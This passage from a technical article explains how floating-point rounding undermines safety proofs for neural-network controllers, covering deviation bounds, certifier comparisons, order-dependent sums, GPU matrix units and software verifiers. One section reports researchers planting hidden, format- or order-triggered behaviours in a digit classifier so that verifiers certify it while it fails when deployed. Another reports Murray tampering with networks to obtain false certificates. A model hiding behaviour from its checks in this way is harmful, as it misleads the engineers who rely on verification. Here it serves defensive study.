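Suppose a network has 784 inputs and then layers of 128 neurons, with s = 2 and t = 5 in every layer. Let the input vector have length at most 10, and let the biases be negligible. In 32-bit arithmetic, κ is 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ for the first layer, so D₁ = 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10 = 0.0023. The later layers have shorter sums and so a smaller κ, but each doubles the error from the layer before. This gives D₂ = 0.0054, D₃ = 0.012 and, after eight layers, D₈ = 0.64. An error budget of 0.25, like the robot's, is enough for six layers but not seven.

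In 16-bit arithmetic, D₁ is about 23, but the exact output of the first layer has length at most 20, so the bound is vacuous after one layer.

The certifier also needs an upper bound on s and t, and the bounds from standard shortcuts are too crude. Murray reports that these shortcuts overestimate the norm of each hidden layer in his networks by a factor of 4 to 16, which compounds over all the layers to a factor of between ten thousand and ten billion.

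The certifier bounds a matrix's spectral norm with a method called Gram iteration. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares its spectral norm. The certifier does this 12 times, applies a crude bound to the result, and then takes the square root 12 times. For a matrix with 512 columns, the crude bound can be up to 22.6 times too large, but the square roots reduce that factor to at most 1.0008. In exact fractions, this calculation took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version does the multiplications in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proved bound on their rounding error. It takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network, and its bounds agree with the exact calculation to within 3.5 parts in 10¹¹.

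### Subtracting the deviation twice

Murray's certificates apply to classifiers, networks that score each possible label and pick the one with the highest score. The margin is the chosen label's score minus another label's. A certificate guarantees that the chosen label still has the highest score for every input within some distance ε, called the radius, of a given input.

In exact arithmetic, the proof can use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin is 2, L is 5 and the input changes by at most ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so it stays at or above 0.5.

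This argument fails in rounded arithmetic because the output moves in jumps. In exact arithmetic, f(x) = (x + 1) − 1 changes exactly as much as x does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 2⁻²⁴ gives 0, but the next larger number, which is 2⁻⁴⁷ higher, gives 2⁻²³. The output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. A largest ratio exists because a computer has finitely many inputs, but it is far too large to be useful. Jia and Rinard saw jumps like this in a real network. When they changed a single pixel by less than a millionth, the scores fluctuated irregularly, even though no ReLU had switched on or off.

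The proof therefore has to use the Lipschitz constant of the exact network, although it starts and ends with the rounded one. It goes through three steps:

1. The certifier runs the rounded network on the given input and gets a margin. The exact margin may be smaller by the deviation at that input.
2. Moving to another input within ε can reduce the exact margin by at most Lε.
3. The rounded margin at the new input may be smaller again, by the largest deviation anywhere within ε.

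The certificate is valid if the computed margin minus Lε and both deviations is still positive. In the example above, deviations of 0.10 and 0.12 leave 2 − 1.5 − 0.22 = 0.28, so the certificate is valid. Deviations of 0.3 each leave −0.1, so the certifier must not issue a certificate. These are deviations of the margin, so Murray also has to bound the rounding in the last layer. He adds the full error bounds for both scores because the machine rounds them separately and their errors may not cancel.

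A controller with an error budget needs only one subtraction, because its safety proof already leaves room for an error in every state.

### Certificates that failed

A Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how sensitive a network is. In the November 2026 revision of his paper, Murray tests whether this slack absorbs the rounding error in the certifier he built with Tobler and Syeda.

For ordinary networks, he found 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers in each of the 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit formats. At 32 bits, the radii were far smaller than any change that would matter for recognising an image. Larger radii were easier to find at 16 bits.

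The results were worse for networks with large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic. A large bias leaves fewer digits for the part of the score that distinguishes one label from another, just as 2²⁴ left none for the 1 in the earlier sum. Murray refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for MNIST test images at the standard radius of 0.3. He also refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and 370 for CIFAR-10. In every case, the certified image and the counterexample were ordinary 8-bit images. These counts are minimums because the search can miss counterexamples.

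Failures at those radii required deliberate tampering, so an engineer who trains a network in-house faces less risk than one who accepts a network from an untrusted designer. Murray's new certifier rejects every one of these false certificates. It also certifies nothing at the standard radii for the networks with large biases, so its bounds for them are sound but vacuous.

### The cost in lost certificates

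Subtracting the deviations also rules out some certificates that may have been true. The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's certifier could certify for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, and the exact arithmetic column shows the share it could certify if the networks didn't round.

| Task | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
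| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The loss is small except for CIFAR-10, where the certifier lost more than half of its certificates. The CIFAR-10 inputs are longer vectors, which produce more rounding error, and the radius is smaller, so the exact proof subtracts less for the change in the image. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the allowance for rounding in the CIFAR-10 network was slightly larger than the allowance for the change in the image. The size of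 the network doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has identical hidden layers and lost only 1.2 percentage points.

The last column uses measurements that anyone can make before deploying a network. Murray runs the network on the same input in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far apart the results are just before the final layer. The 64-bit result has its own tiny deviation bound. Adding that bound to the measured difference gives a proved bound on how far the 32-bit result is from the exact one. A measurement at one input can't cover its neighbours, but the same run also gives the actual lengths of the vectors inside the network. The certifier increases these lengths by the most that a change of ε in the input could add, then uses them instead of the worst-case values of r. On CIFAR-10, this recovered about half of the lost certificates.

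Width also matters, but less. When Murray trained networks on the particle-collision task, the worst-case loss rose from 0.4 percentage points with 128 neurons per layer to 5.9 with 1,024. With measurements, the loss never exceeded 1.4 points.

### Murray's certifier against ERAN

Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that can also account for rounding in the network. ERAN uses linear bounds, like those in the section on enclosures. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly and each tool certified. Murray's 32-bit figures include the measurements.

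| Task | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit, modified | ERAN, 32-bit, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 | 0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

The released version of ERAN calculates its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic when it certifies a 32-bit network, and those bounds become nearly useless on four of the five tasks. Murray modified ERAN to calculate in 64 bits while allowing for 32-bit rounding in the network, but it still lost most of its certificates on three tasks. ERAN allows for rounding in every product of its analysis, and these allowances compound across the network's depth and width. Murray's method keeps one number per layer and subtracts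 the resulting error bound from the margin at the end.

This comparison favours ERAN in two ways. The modified version doesn't fully allow for the rounding of additions, so it may certify more than it should. It also checked a smaller set of images around each test image, so there was less to prove. But all five networks had been trained to suit Lipschitz certificates, which probably helps Murray's method, and a comparison on networks trained for ERAN could give quite different results.

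His certifier was also much faster. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, plus up to a minute and a half of preparation for each of these networks, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, and neither could certify anything in 16-bit. An engineer who can run the controller in 64 bits can therefore avoid most of this trouble. The deviation bound is still necessary, because Murray found 64-bit counterexamples too.

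Other sound methods have been limited to smaller networks. Murray notes that one verifier was evaluated on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Another approach translates the network into a C program and checks it with a general program verifier, but such verifiers solve few of the problems in a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 parameters. Murray's smallest network is larger than that, with 216,000 parameters.

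### Tools for short formulas

For a controller that is a short formula rather than a large network, general rounding-analysis tools usually give tighter bounds than matrix norms do.

FPTaylor suits a short nonlinear formula in a fixed format. It automates the kind of calculation used above for the robot's rule. It writes the total error as one function of the inputs and finds the maximum of that function. Bounding the three errors separately would give 28.6u instead of 20.5u, because it would combine the largest q, at the wall, with the largest v, 100 m away.

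Daisy is the better choice while the designer can still change the code or number format. It can generate fixed-point programs, analyse formulas that mix precisions, and search for an equivalent formula with a smaller error bound, according to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026).

Gappa is useful when the bound needs a proof that an independent program can check. It particularly suits small library routines, such as those for sines and logarithms, where a tight bound allows a faster implementation. *Certifying floating-point implementations using Gappa* (2008) describes handwritten proofs of such routines as extremely error-prone, and fully formal proofs as accessible only to experts and easily broken by code changes.

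*FloatLib* (2026) offers a library for unusual number formats in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Users can define their own format and rounding rule. The program and its proofs use the same definition of the arithmetic, so programmers can speed up the code for an operation without redoing the error analysis.

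## Bound the result when the arithmetic varies

The deviation bounds in the previous section assume that the engineer knows how the controller's chip rounds, but often nobody knows exactly. The same network may run on a laptop during testing, on a graphics processor (GPU) in a data centre, and on a small embedded chip in the finished machine. Each of these deployment environments (the hardware, number format, libraries and settings under which the controller runs) can give a slightly different output for the same input, and a safety proof has to cover every output that the real machine might compute.

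### What can change

The table lists the main differences between environments, and whether the error bound γₙ from the previous section still holds.

| What varies | Effect | Does the γₙ bound hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of additions | Rounding happens at different points | Yes |
| Batch size (how many inputs the chip processes together) | Can change the order of additions | Yes |
| Fused multiply-add | One rounding instead of two | Yes |
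| Number format | Different unit roundoff | Only with that format's u, plus an allowance for converting the inputs |
| Replacing subnormals with zero | Tiny numbers disappear | Yes, with a larger absolute allowance |
| Library functions such as tanh | Different approximations | No, each function needs its own error bound |
| Matrix units in GPUs | Truncation, sometimes to very few digits | Not in general |

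A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds only at the end. Let a and b both be 1 + 2⁻¹², and let c be −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴, which needs one more binary digit than a 32-bit float can hold. A chip that rounds the product before adding c gets 0, while a fused instruction gets 2⁻²⁴. The γₙ bound covers both, because skipping a rounding is the same as making a rounding error of zero.

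### One sum, three answers

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the answer to a sum can depend on how the machine groups the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 2, and every step is exact. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the 1s gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ and both 1s are lost. A machine that first computes 1 + 2²⁴ and 1 − 2²⁴ and then adds the results gets 1.

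Suppose a verifier has to prove that this sum is above 1.5. Adding from left to right in interval arithmetic gives [2, 2], so the verifier reports that the property is true. The interval contains the exact answer, but the proof is wrong for a machine that gets 0. Rounding the interval outwards makes no difference here, because every addition in that order is exact.

If the verifier starts with 2²⁴ instead, outward rounding gives [0, 4], which contains all three possible answers. But a verifier can't try every order of a long sum, because four numbers can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in more than 34 million. Starting with the largest number doesn't always work either. On a chip that truncates, adding 2²⁴ − 1, 3 and 2 in that order is exact and gives 2²⁴ + 4, so the interval contains only that number. Adding the 2 before the 3 gives 2²⁴ + 2, which is outside the interval.

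The γₙ bound is the same for every order, so it requires no search. As with the similar sum in the previous section, it allows an error of about 6. The exact answer is 2, so every machine that rounds each 32-bit addition correctly must get an answer between about −4 and 8, adding in any order. This enclosure is six times as wide as the true range from 0 to 2.

### Why the order changes

Most of the recent work on this problem comes from people who run large language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders in 64-bit arithmetic produced 102 different totals.

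Thinking Machines Lab found that timing is rarely the reason that language models give varying answers, though engineers often blame it for such differences. Timing can matter if each of a GPU's many cores adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, because the order of the additions then depends on which core is fastest. Kernels, the GPU programs that compute a language model's output, usually avoid shared totals of this kind, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time.

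Changes in batch size are a more common cause of varying results. When a kernel has many inputs, it can give each core whole sums to compute. With only a few inputs, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. A user can therefore repeat a request and get a different answer, even though every kernel is deterministic.

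In its matrix example, the lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, once alone and once together with 2,047 other rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each entry in the result is a sum of 4,096 products whose magnitudes add up to about 2 × 10⁹, so the γₙ bound for 32-bit arithmetic puts each entry within about 500,000 of its exact value. The bound thus allows the two results to differ by about a million, 600 times the difference the lab saw.

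*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and type of GPUs to the list of causes. It finds that a small rounding difference early in a language model's answer can lead to a completely different chain of reasoning. Small differences can also lead a controller to take different actions, but a proof with an error budget only requires each output to stay within the budget, even if two runs differ.

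### What the verifiers missed

Szász and colleagues examined whether existing verifiers cover these differences. They treat the output of a deployed network as the set of all results its environment could produce, and a practically sound verifier must cover the whole set.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic fails this test in any environment that might use any order, whatever the rounding mode. Their counterexample is essentially the sum above. But if the environment always uses one order, and the verifier follows that order in the same number format, the interval is guaranteed to contain the machine's answer. When the order varies, a verifier can get a sound lower bound by following the order that gives the lowest result, and a sound upper bound by following the one that gives the highest, though they suspect that finding those orders is NP-hard.

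More elaborate methods have the same weakness. For a sum of constants, linear bound propagation reduces to interval arithmetic. The zonotope method in ERAN adds an allowance for rounding at every step, but the allowance covers only the order in which the verifier does the additions. If the verifier adds nine 1s together and then adds 2²⁴, its lower bound is above 2²⁴, but a machine that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s one at a time gets exactly 2²⁴.

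To test real tools, they planted hidden behaviours in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The number format or the order of addition triggered these behaviours, rather than anything in the image. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. In each environment, a network labelled either 98.11% of the test images correctly or, if the hidden behaviour was active, 0.11%. One network switched between these two accuracies when the batch size changed from one image to ten on the same GPU.

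| Trigger | Environments where the behaviour appeared | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit in one version, 64-bit in another | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The ten set-ups came from eight verifiers, two of them from the α,β-CROWN framework that won the competitions described earlier. Every verifier missed at least two of the four behaviours. With the format trigger, tools working in 64-bit arithmetic certified 94 to 97 of the first 100 test images, although the network got almost every image wrong in 32-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder order trigger to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of operations inside the verifier could have covered the bad result by accident.

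The last row is weaker evidence than the others. None of the eight environments in the experiment activated that behaviour, so the verifiers' answers were correct for all of them. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still find it, because it is very hard to list every order that a complicated environment might use. They concede that their planted behaviours involve very large weights, which anyone who looked would notice. The main danger comes from an untrusted designer, as it does with the networks that Murray tampered with.

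### A bound for every order

Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, and they expect the problem to require too much computation without strong assumptions about the environment. That seems too pessimistic, because γₙ takes almost no time to compute, although finding the exact lowest and highest results may well be intractable. Because Murray's certifier uses γₙ, the certification rates in the previous section already reflect any loss from covering every order. His machine-checked proof covers only one order, so extending it to the others depends on a textbook result.

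This method gives wider bounds, and if a network has huge terms that cancel, the bound is still too wide to prove anything useful. But "unknown" is the right answer for a network whose behaviour depends on the order of addition.

Overflow can also depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 3 × 10³⁸ + 3 × 10³⁸ − 3 × 10³⁸ overflows when evaluated from left to right, but not if the subtraction is done first. Murray's overflow check works for every order because it adds the magnitudes of the terms and ignores cancellation.

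This is usually the easiest choice for a controller with a generous error budget. Rounding uses so little of the robot's budget that its engineers have no reason to control the order of operations. If the bound is too wide, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic divides it by about 500 million. For the eight-layer example in the previous section, that would reduce the bound from 0.64 to about 10⁻⁹.

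### Chips that round differently

The γₙ bound assumes that the chip rounds each operation to the nearest number in a known format. Many GPUs do most of their neural-network arithmetic in matrix units, which multiply small blocks of matrices in one step and generally don't round that way. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's documentation, which leaves the order of accumulation, the rounding and the handling of subnormal inputs "unspecified".

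Researchers therefore have to work out the rules by experiment. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, tested the matrix units of eleven NVIDIA GPUs on inputs for which different designs would give different answers. They wrote software models from the results, compared the models with the chips on ten million random inputs, and corrected the models until they matched. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, did the same for three generations of AMD chips.

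They found that an NVIDIA matrix unit typically adds a group of products at once. It lines up their binary digits with those of the largest, cuts off the digits beyond a fixed number of places, adds what is left and truncates the total. The table shows how the details vary among units that return a 32-bit result.

| Chip | Input format | Products added at once | Binary places kept | Final rounding |
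|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 16-bit | 4 | 23 | Truncate |
| NVIDIA A100 | 16-bit | 8 | 24 | Truncate |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16-bit | 16 | 25 | Truncate |
| AMD MI100 | 16-bit (IEEE half precision) | 4 | All | To nearest |
| NVIDIA H100 | 8-bit | 32 | 13 | Truncate |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8-bit | 32 | 25 | Truncate |

Suppose the inputs are 8-bit numbers, one product is 1 and the other 31 are each 2⁻¹⁴. The exact sum is about 1.0019. A B200 returns this sum correctly, but an H100 keeps only 13 binary places, so it drops all 31 small products and returns 1. An engineer who sees a 32-bit output and uses γ₃₂ for 32-bit arithmetic would allow for an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The actual error is about 1,000 times larger, so a proof that relied on that bound would be wrong.

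The H100 itself can give either answer. Its second instruction for 8-bit inputs converts them to 16 bits and keeps 25 places, so the result is 1.0019. A library or compiler usually chooses the instruction, and the engineer may never see which one it chose.

With 16-bit inputs, the problem is much smaller but does not always disappear. On a V100, if one product is 1 and the other three are just under 2⁻²³, the unit drops all three. The error is then about 1.5 times the γ₄ bound.

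An engineer can derive a new bound from the measured behaviour. In the H100's 8-bit unit, each step adds 32 products to a running total, and each of these 33 numbers loses less than 2⁻¹³ times the largest of them. The error per step is therefore at most about 0.4% of that largest number. A sum of 3,072 products takes 96 steps, so the total error could reach almost 40% of the largest number in any step. That bound is too wide for most purposes.

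Anyone relying on such a bound must also trust the measured model. Ten million tests are a tiny sample, since 16 products of 8-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis discovered an undocumented rule for extremely small numbers after a user reported on GitHub that a model disagreed with the real chips. Khattak and colleagues found that the AMD MI100 adds the products within each group exactly, whereas an earlier study had reported only three extra binary places.

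The next AMD generation, which includes the MI210 and MI250, does not support 16-bit subnormal numbers. The exact product of 2⁻¹⁵ and 2¹⁵ is 1, but 2⁻¹⁵ is subnormal in the usual 16-bit format, so these chips treat it as zero and compute the product as 0. Replacing subnormals with zero hardly changed the error bound in 32-bit arithmetic, but here it can cause an error of 1 in a single multiplication. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make small matrix products match across devices.

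Better documentation from manufacturers would help, and so would formal models. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* describes three generations of NVIDIA matrix units as logical formulas that an automatic solver can analyze. Until manufacturers commit to such a description, engineers who need a proof can avoid the problem by using 64-bit arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the 64-bit matrix units of the A100, H100 and B200 comply with the usual floating-point standard.

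### Fixing the order

If engineers make the machine always add in the same order, the verifier can follow that order instead of covering every possible one, and get a much tighter interval. On a machine that always adds from left to right, the verifier could prove that the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ lies in the interval [2, 2].

For a small controller that processes one input at a time on one chip, engineers may be able to fix the order just by freezing the program and its libraries. The proof then applies only to that configuration, so a driver update or a replacement chip could invalidate it. A fixed order can also give an inaccurate result, as when a machine that always starts with 2²⁴ gets 0 every time.

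To give repeatable results on a shared server, kernels have to add each input's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released kernels that do this. According to a user's summary in the OpenAI forum thread *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one task took 42 seconds with these kernels and 26 seconds without them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, in the same month as the release.

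The slowdown can be greater when only some users need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a deterministic answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

Later systems have reduced this overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a production language model uses such kernels throughout, with negligible overhead when generating text, although this is the developer's own assessment. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable size so most of the fast kernels can keep their usual order, but the padding wastes some computation.

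Some earlier solutions also left a gap, because a kernel may perform its operations in a fixed order while the choice between kernels still depends on the batch, as *Detent* (2026) points out. *Detent* makes that choice independent of the batch too, and its developers claim nearly normal speed. AI systems now write GPU kernels, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) proposes rejecting any AI-written kernel whose output for one input depends on the rest of the batch.

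All of these methods need the hardware to stay the same. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, batch-invariant kernels give identical results only with the same model, software and device. Under those conditions, anyone can check a claimed output by rerunning the model and looking for an exact match. Across different GPUs, the checker has to accept small differences, up to a tolerance that someone has to choose.

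### Making the order irrelevant

Integer addition is associative, so a controller that uses integers or fixed-point numbers can add them in any order and get the same result. Each product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 2¹⁴ in magnitude, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them. Converting a network's weights to 8 bits introduces an error that has to fit in the error budget, but that error is the same on every chip.

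Two design details can make the result depend on the order of addition again. The first is rounding partial sums, because the result then depends on which terms each partial sum contains. The code should instead round each product separately or round only the final total. The second is saturation, where a chip holds an overflowing total at the top of its range. With 16-bit totals, 30,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 gives 12,767 from left to right, because the first addition stops at 32,767. Subtracting before adding the 10,000 gives the correct 20,000. A chip that wraps round gets 20,000 in either order, because if the addition overflows, the subtraction wraps the total back into range.

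Reproducible summation gives floating-point numbers the same advantage. The most direct method keeps a total with enough digits to hold every product exactly and rounds once, at the end. With 16-bit inputs this takes 80 bits plus room for carries, but with 32-bit inputs it takes at least 554. The AMD MI100 does something similar for groups of four 16-bit products, but it rounds after each group, so the order of the groups still affects the result.

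Another method takes less computation. It rounds every number to a common grid, coarse enough for all the additions to be exact. In the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, a grid of even numbers turns both 1s into 0, so the total is 0 whatever the order of the additions. The program can recover the lost part by adding up the remainders, 1 and 1, on a finer grid, which brings the total to 2. This takes extra passes over the data. The method also relies on the chip rounding each addition correctly, so it can't repair the results of a matrix unit that has already dropped the digits.

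## Check the program, the circuit and the proof

A deviation bound is a theorem about a formula in a particular number format. A mistake in the program, the circuit or the proof checker can still invalidate the guarantee.

### A function that should never fall

Some neural networks use the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), in place of smoother functions because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not true of a one-line C program for SoftSign in 32-bit arithmetic. The program's output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.0000029, the third floating-point number above 15.

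The cause is the addition in the denominator. Neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2⁻²⁰ apart just above 15 and twice as far apart just above 16, so adding 1 can lose the last binary digit.

| x | x + 1 after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 2⁻²⁰ | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2 × 2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 2 × 2⁻²⁰ | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰ | 16 + 4 × 2⁻²⁰ | 0.93749994 |

The exact output rises by about 10⁻⁸ from the first row to the last, less than a fifth of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers there.

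A fall of 6 × 10⁻⁸ would not matter to the robot, whose error budget is 0.25 m/s, but it can matter to a proof that assumes the function never falls. Such a proof may check a whole range by evaluating the function only at the two ends of the range. Manino and colleagues use this shortcut to find the correct answers for some of their test networks, half of which contain SoftSign. In 32-bit arithmetic, those answers are reliable only if the tested properties leave a small margin.

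### Eight verifiers on neural-network code

A software verifier checks whether a program meets a condition and, unlike most neural-network verifiers, takes the program's rounding into account. Manino and colleagues built the benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well this works. It has 912 tasks in C, ranging from single functions to complete networks, and the condition is true in 450 of them.

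The researchers needed to know the right answers in advance to score the tools. They tested the mathematical functions on every possible 32-bit input, and found that 29 of the 115 conditions they had written for mathematical and activation functions were false. They also reran the known counterexamples for two groups of networks from the VNN-COMP competition on the C code, and dropped the two properties whose counterexamples no longer worked. The 125 "safe" answers in those groups are less certain, because they come from verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

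Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. A false alarm is a report of a fault that does not exist, and a wrong proof is a "safe" verdict on a program that can fail.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
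| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. Engineers can catch a false alarm by running the program on the reported input, if the tool supplies one. A wrong proof is more dangerous because it gives engineers no input to test.

ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, has performed very differently from version to version on the same 912 tasks. The 2022 version produced 234 wrong proofs because of a bug in a proof method that had nothing to do with floating point, and nobody noticed the bug until the first version of the benchmark came out. The 2024 version, which looks like the best choice in the table, made no mistakes. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but gave ten wrong proofs, and the 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114.

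The tools also scale poorly. The average verifier solved 42% of the tasks about a single layer with at most ten inputs, but less than 10% of those about small complete networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks about trained controllers, such as one for a lunar lander, and no other tool solved any. These controllers have at most 256 neurons per layer, and the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic handle far larger networks. In practice, an engineer would therefore use one of those verifiers together with a deviation bound, and use the software verifier to check something simpler.

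### Functions from the mathematical library

Many programs call library functions such as tanh or exp, and a verifier can't analyse the call without information about what the function returns. The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of library functions, and even of addition and multiplication, to whoever implements the language. The latest standard, C23, is meant to bring the mathematical library into line with the floating-point standard.

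CBMC often handles an unknown function by letting it return any number, perhaps within an obvious range such as −1 to 1 for a cosine. This adds behaviours that the real program doesn't have, and Manino and colleagues found that it caused most of CBMC's false alarms.

They therefore gave the verifiers the C source code of the missing functions, first from the MUSL library and then from CORE-MATH. MUSL is designed to keep errors small, while CORE-MATH rounds correctly and its algorithms have formal proofs. With either library, the average share of correct verdicts fell from 10.9% to 9.8%, and the share of incorrect ones fell from about 3% to between 1% and 1.5%.

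The averages combine very different results from individual tools. With MUSL, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while PeSCo's incorrect verdicts rose from 10 to 45. UAutomizer, 2LS and DIVINE answered "unknown" to every task, including those that never call the library. Manino and colleagues think the tools that solved fewer tasks did so simply because they had more code to analyse.

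An engineer who can choose the network's design can avoid much of this trouble by using ReLU, which only compares its input with zero.

### Simpler properties and better results

Software verifiers do much better on ordinary programs, as the yearly SV-COMP competition shows. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, evaluated 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. The scoring discourages guessing. A verifier earns 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for a wrong one, while it earns 1 point for finding a real fault and loses 16 for a false alarm.

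UAutomizer won overall, with 16,550 tasks solved, seven false alarms and three wrong proofs. CPAchecker came second on points, although it solved more tasks (21,632), with fewer false alarms (four) and no wrong proofs. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 was added to the competition's tasks that year, and Manino and colleagues report moderate improvements in some tools.

Success depends strongly on the property. The table shows the winner of three categories.

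| Property | Winner | Solved | Tasks | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 4,145 | 0 | 2 |
| No integer overflow | UParalizer | 6,700 | 8,218 | 0 | 0 |
| A given error is never reached | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 14,375 | 2 | 0 |

A numerical proof assumes the first two properties. If a program reads past the end of its table of weights, it computes nonsense, however tight the deviation bound is. A software verifier can rule out such errors, and the deviation bound covers rounding.

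SV-COMP also requires evidence for most verifiers' answers. A verifier that reports a program as correct normally has to supply a witness, such as a list of invariants, and a second tool has to confirm it. Floating-point programs are an exception because the competition doesn't yet support witnesses of correctness for that category, so a "safe" verdict there counts as correct if it matches the expected answer. The tools that check witnesses can also be wrong. In 2026, the best tool for checking witnesses of correctness handled 74,061 of them and wrongly confirmed 11.

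### What a compiler may change

A compiler translates a C program into machine instructions, and some of its options allow it to change the arithmetic. GCC and Clang, two widely used C compilers, have an option called "fast math" that lets them treat floating-point numbers like real numbers. The compiler may then reorder a sum, replace a division with multiplication by a reciprocal, or simplify (x + 1) − 1 to x. Simplifications like the last one can remove the steps that a careful summation method uses to recover lost digits.

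Fast math also lets the compiler assume that the special value "not a number" never occurs. Suppose the robot's program tests whether the computed gap is "not a number" and brakes if it is. The compiler may delete the test because it assumes the result is always false. A proof about the C program would still be correct, but the robot would no longer have that protection.

Compilers can also change results without this option. GCC, for example, normally fuses a × b + c into a single instruction when the processor has one. The γₙ bound from the earlier sections covers this change, but a proof that tracks the exact result of each rounding doesn't.

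Xavier Leroy and his colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq (then called Coq) to prove the correctness of CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language. They proved that if CompCert produces assembly code from a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the code does only what the program allows. CompCert gives floating-point operations their standard meaning, rounded to nearest, and doesn't reorder or fuse them. A deviation bound for the source program therefore also holds for the assembly code.

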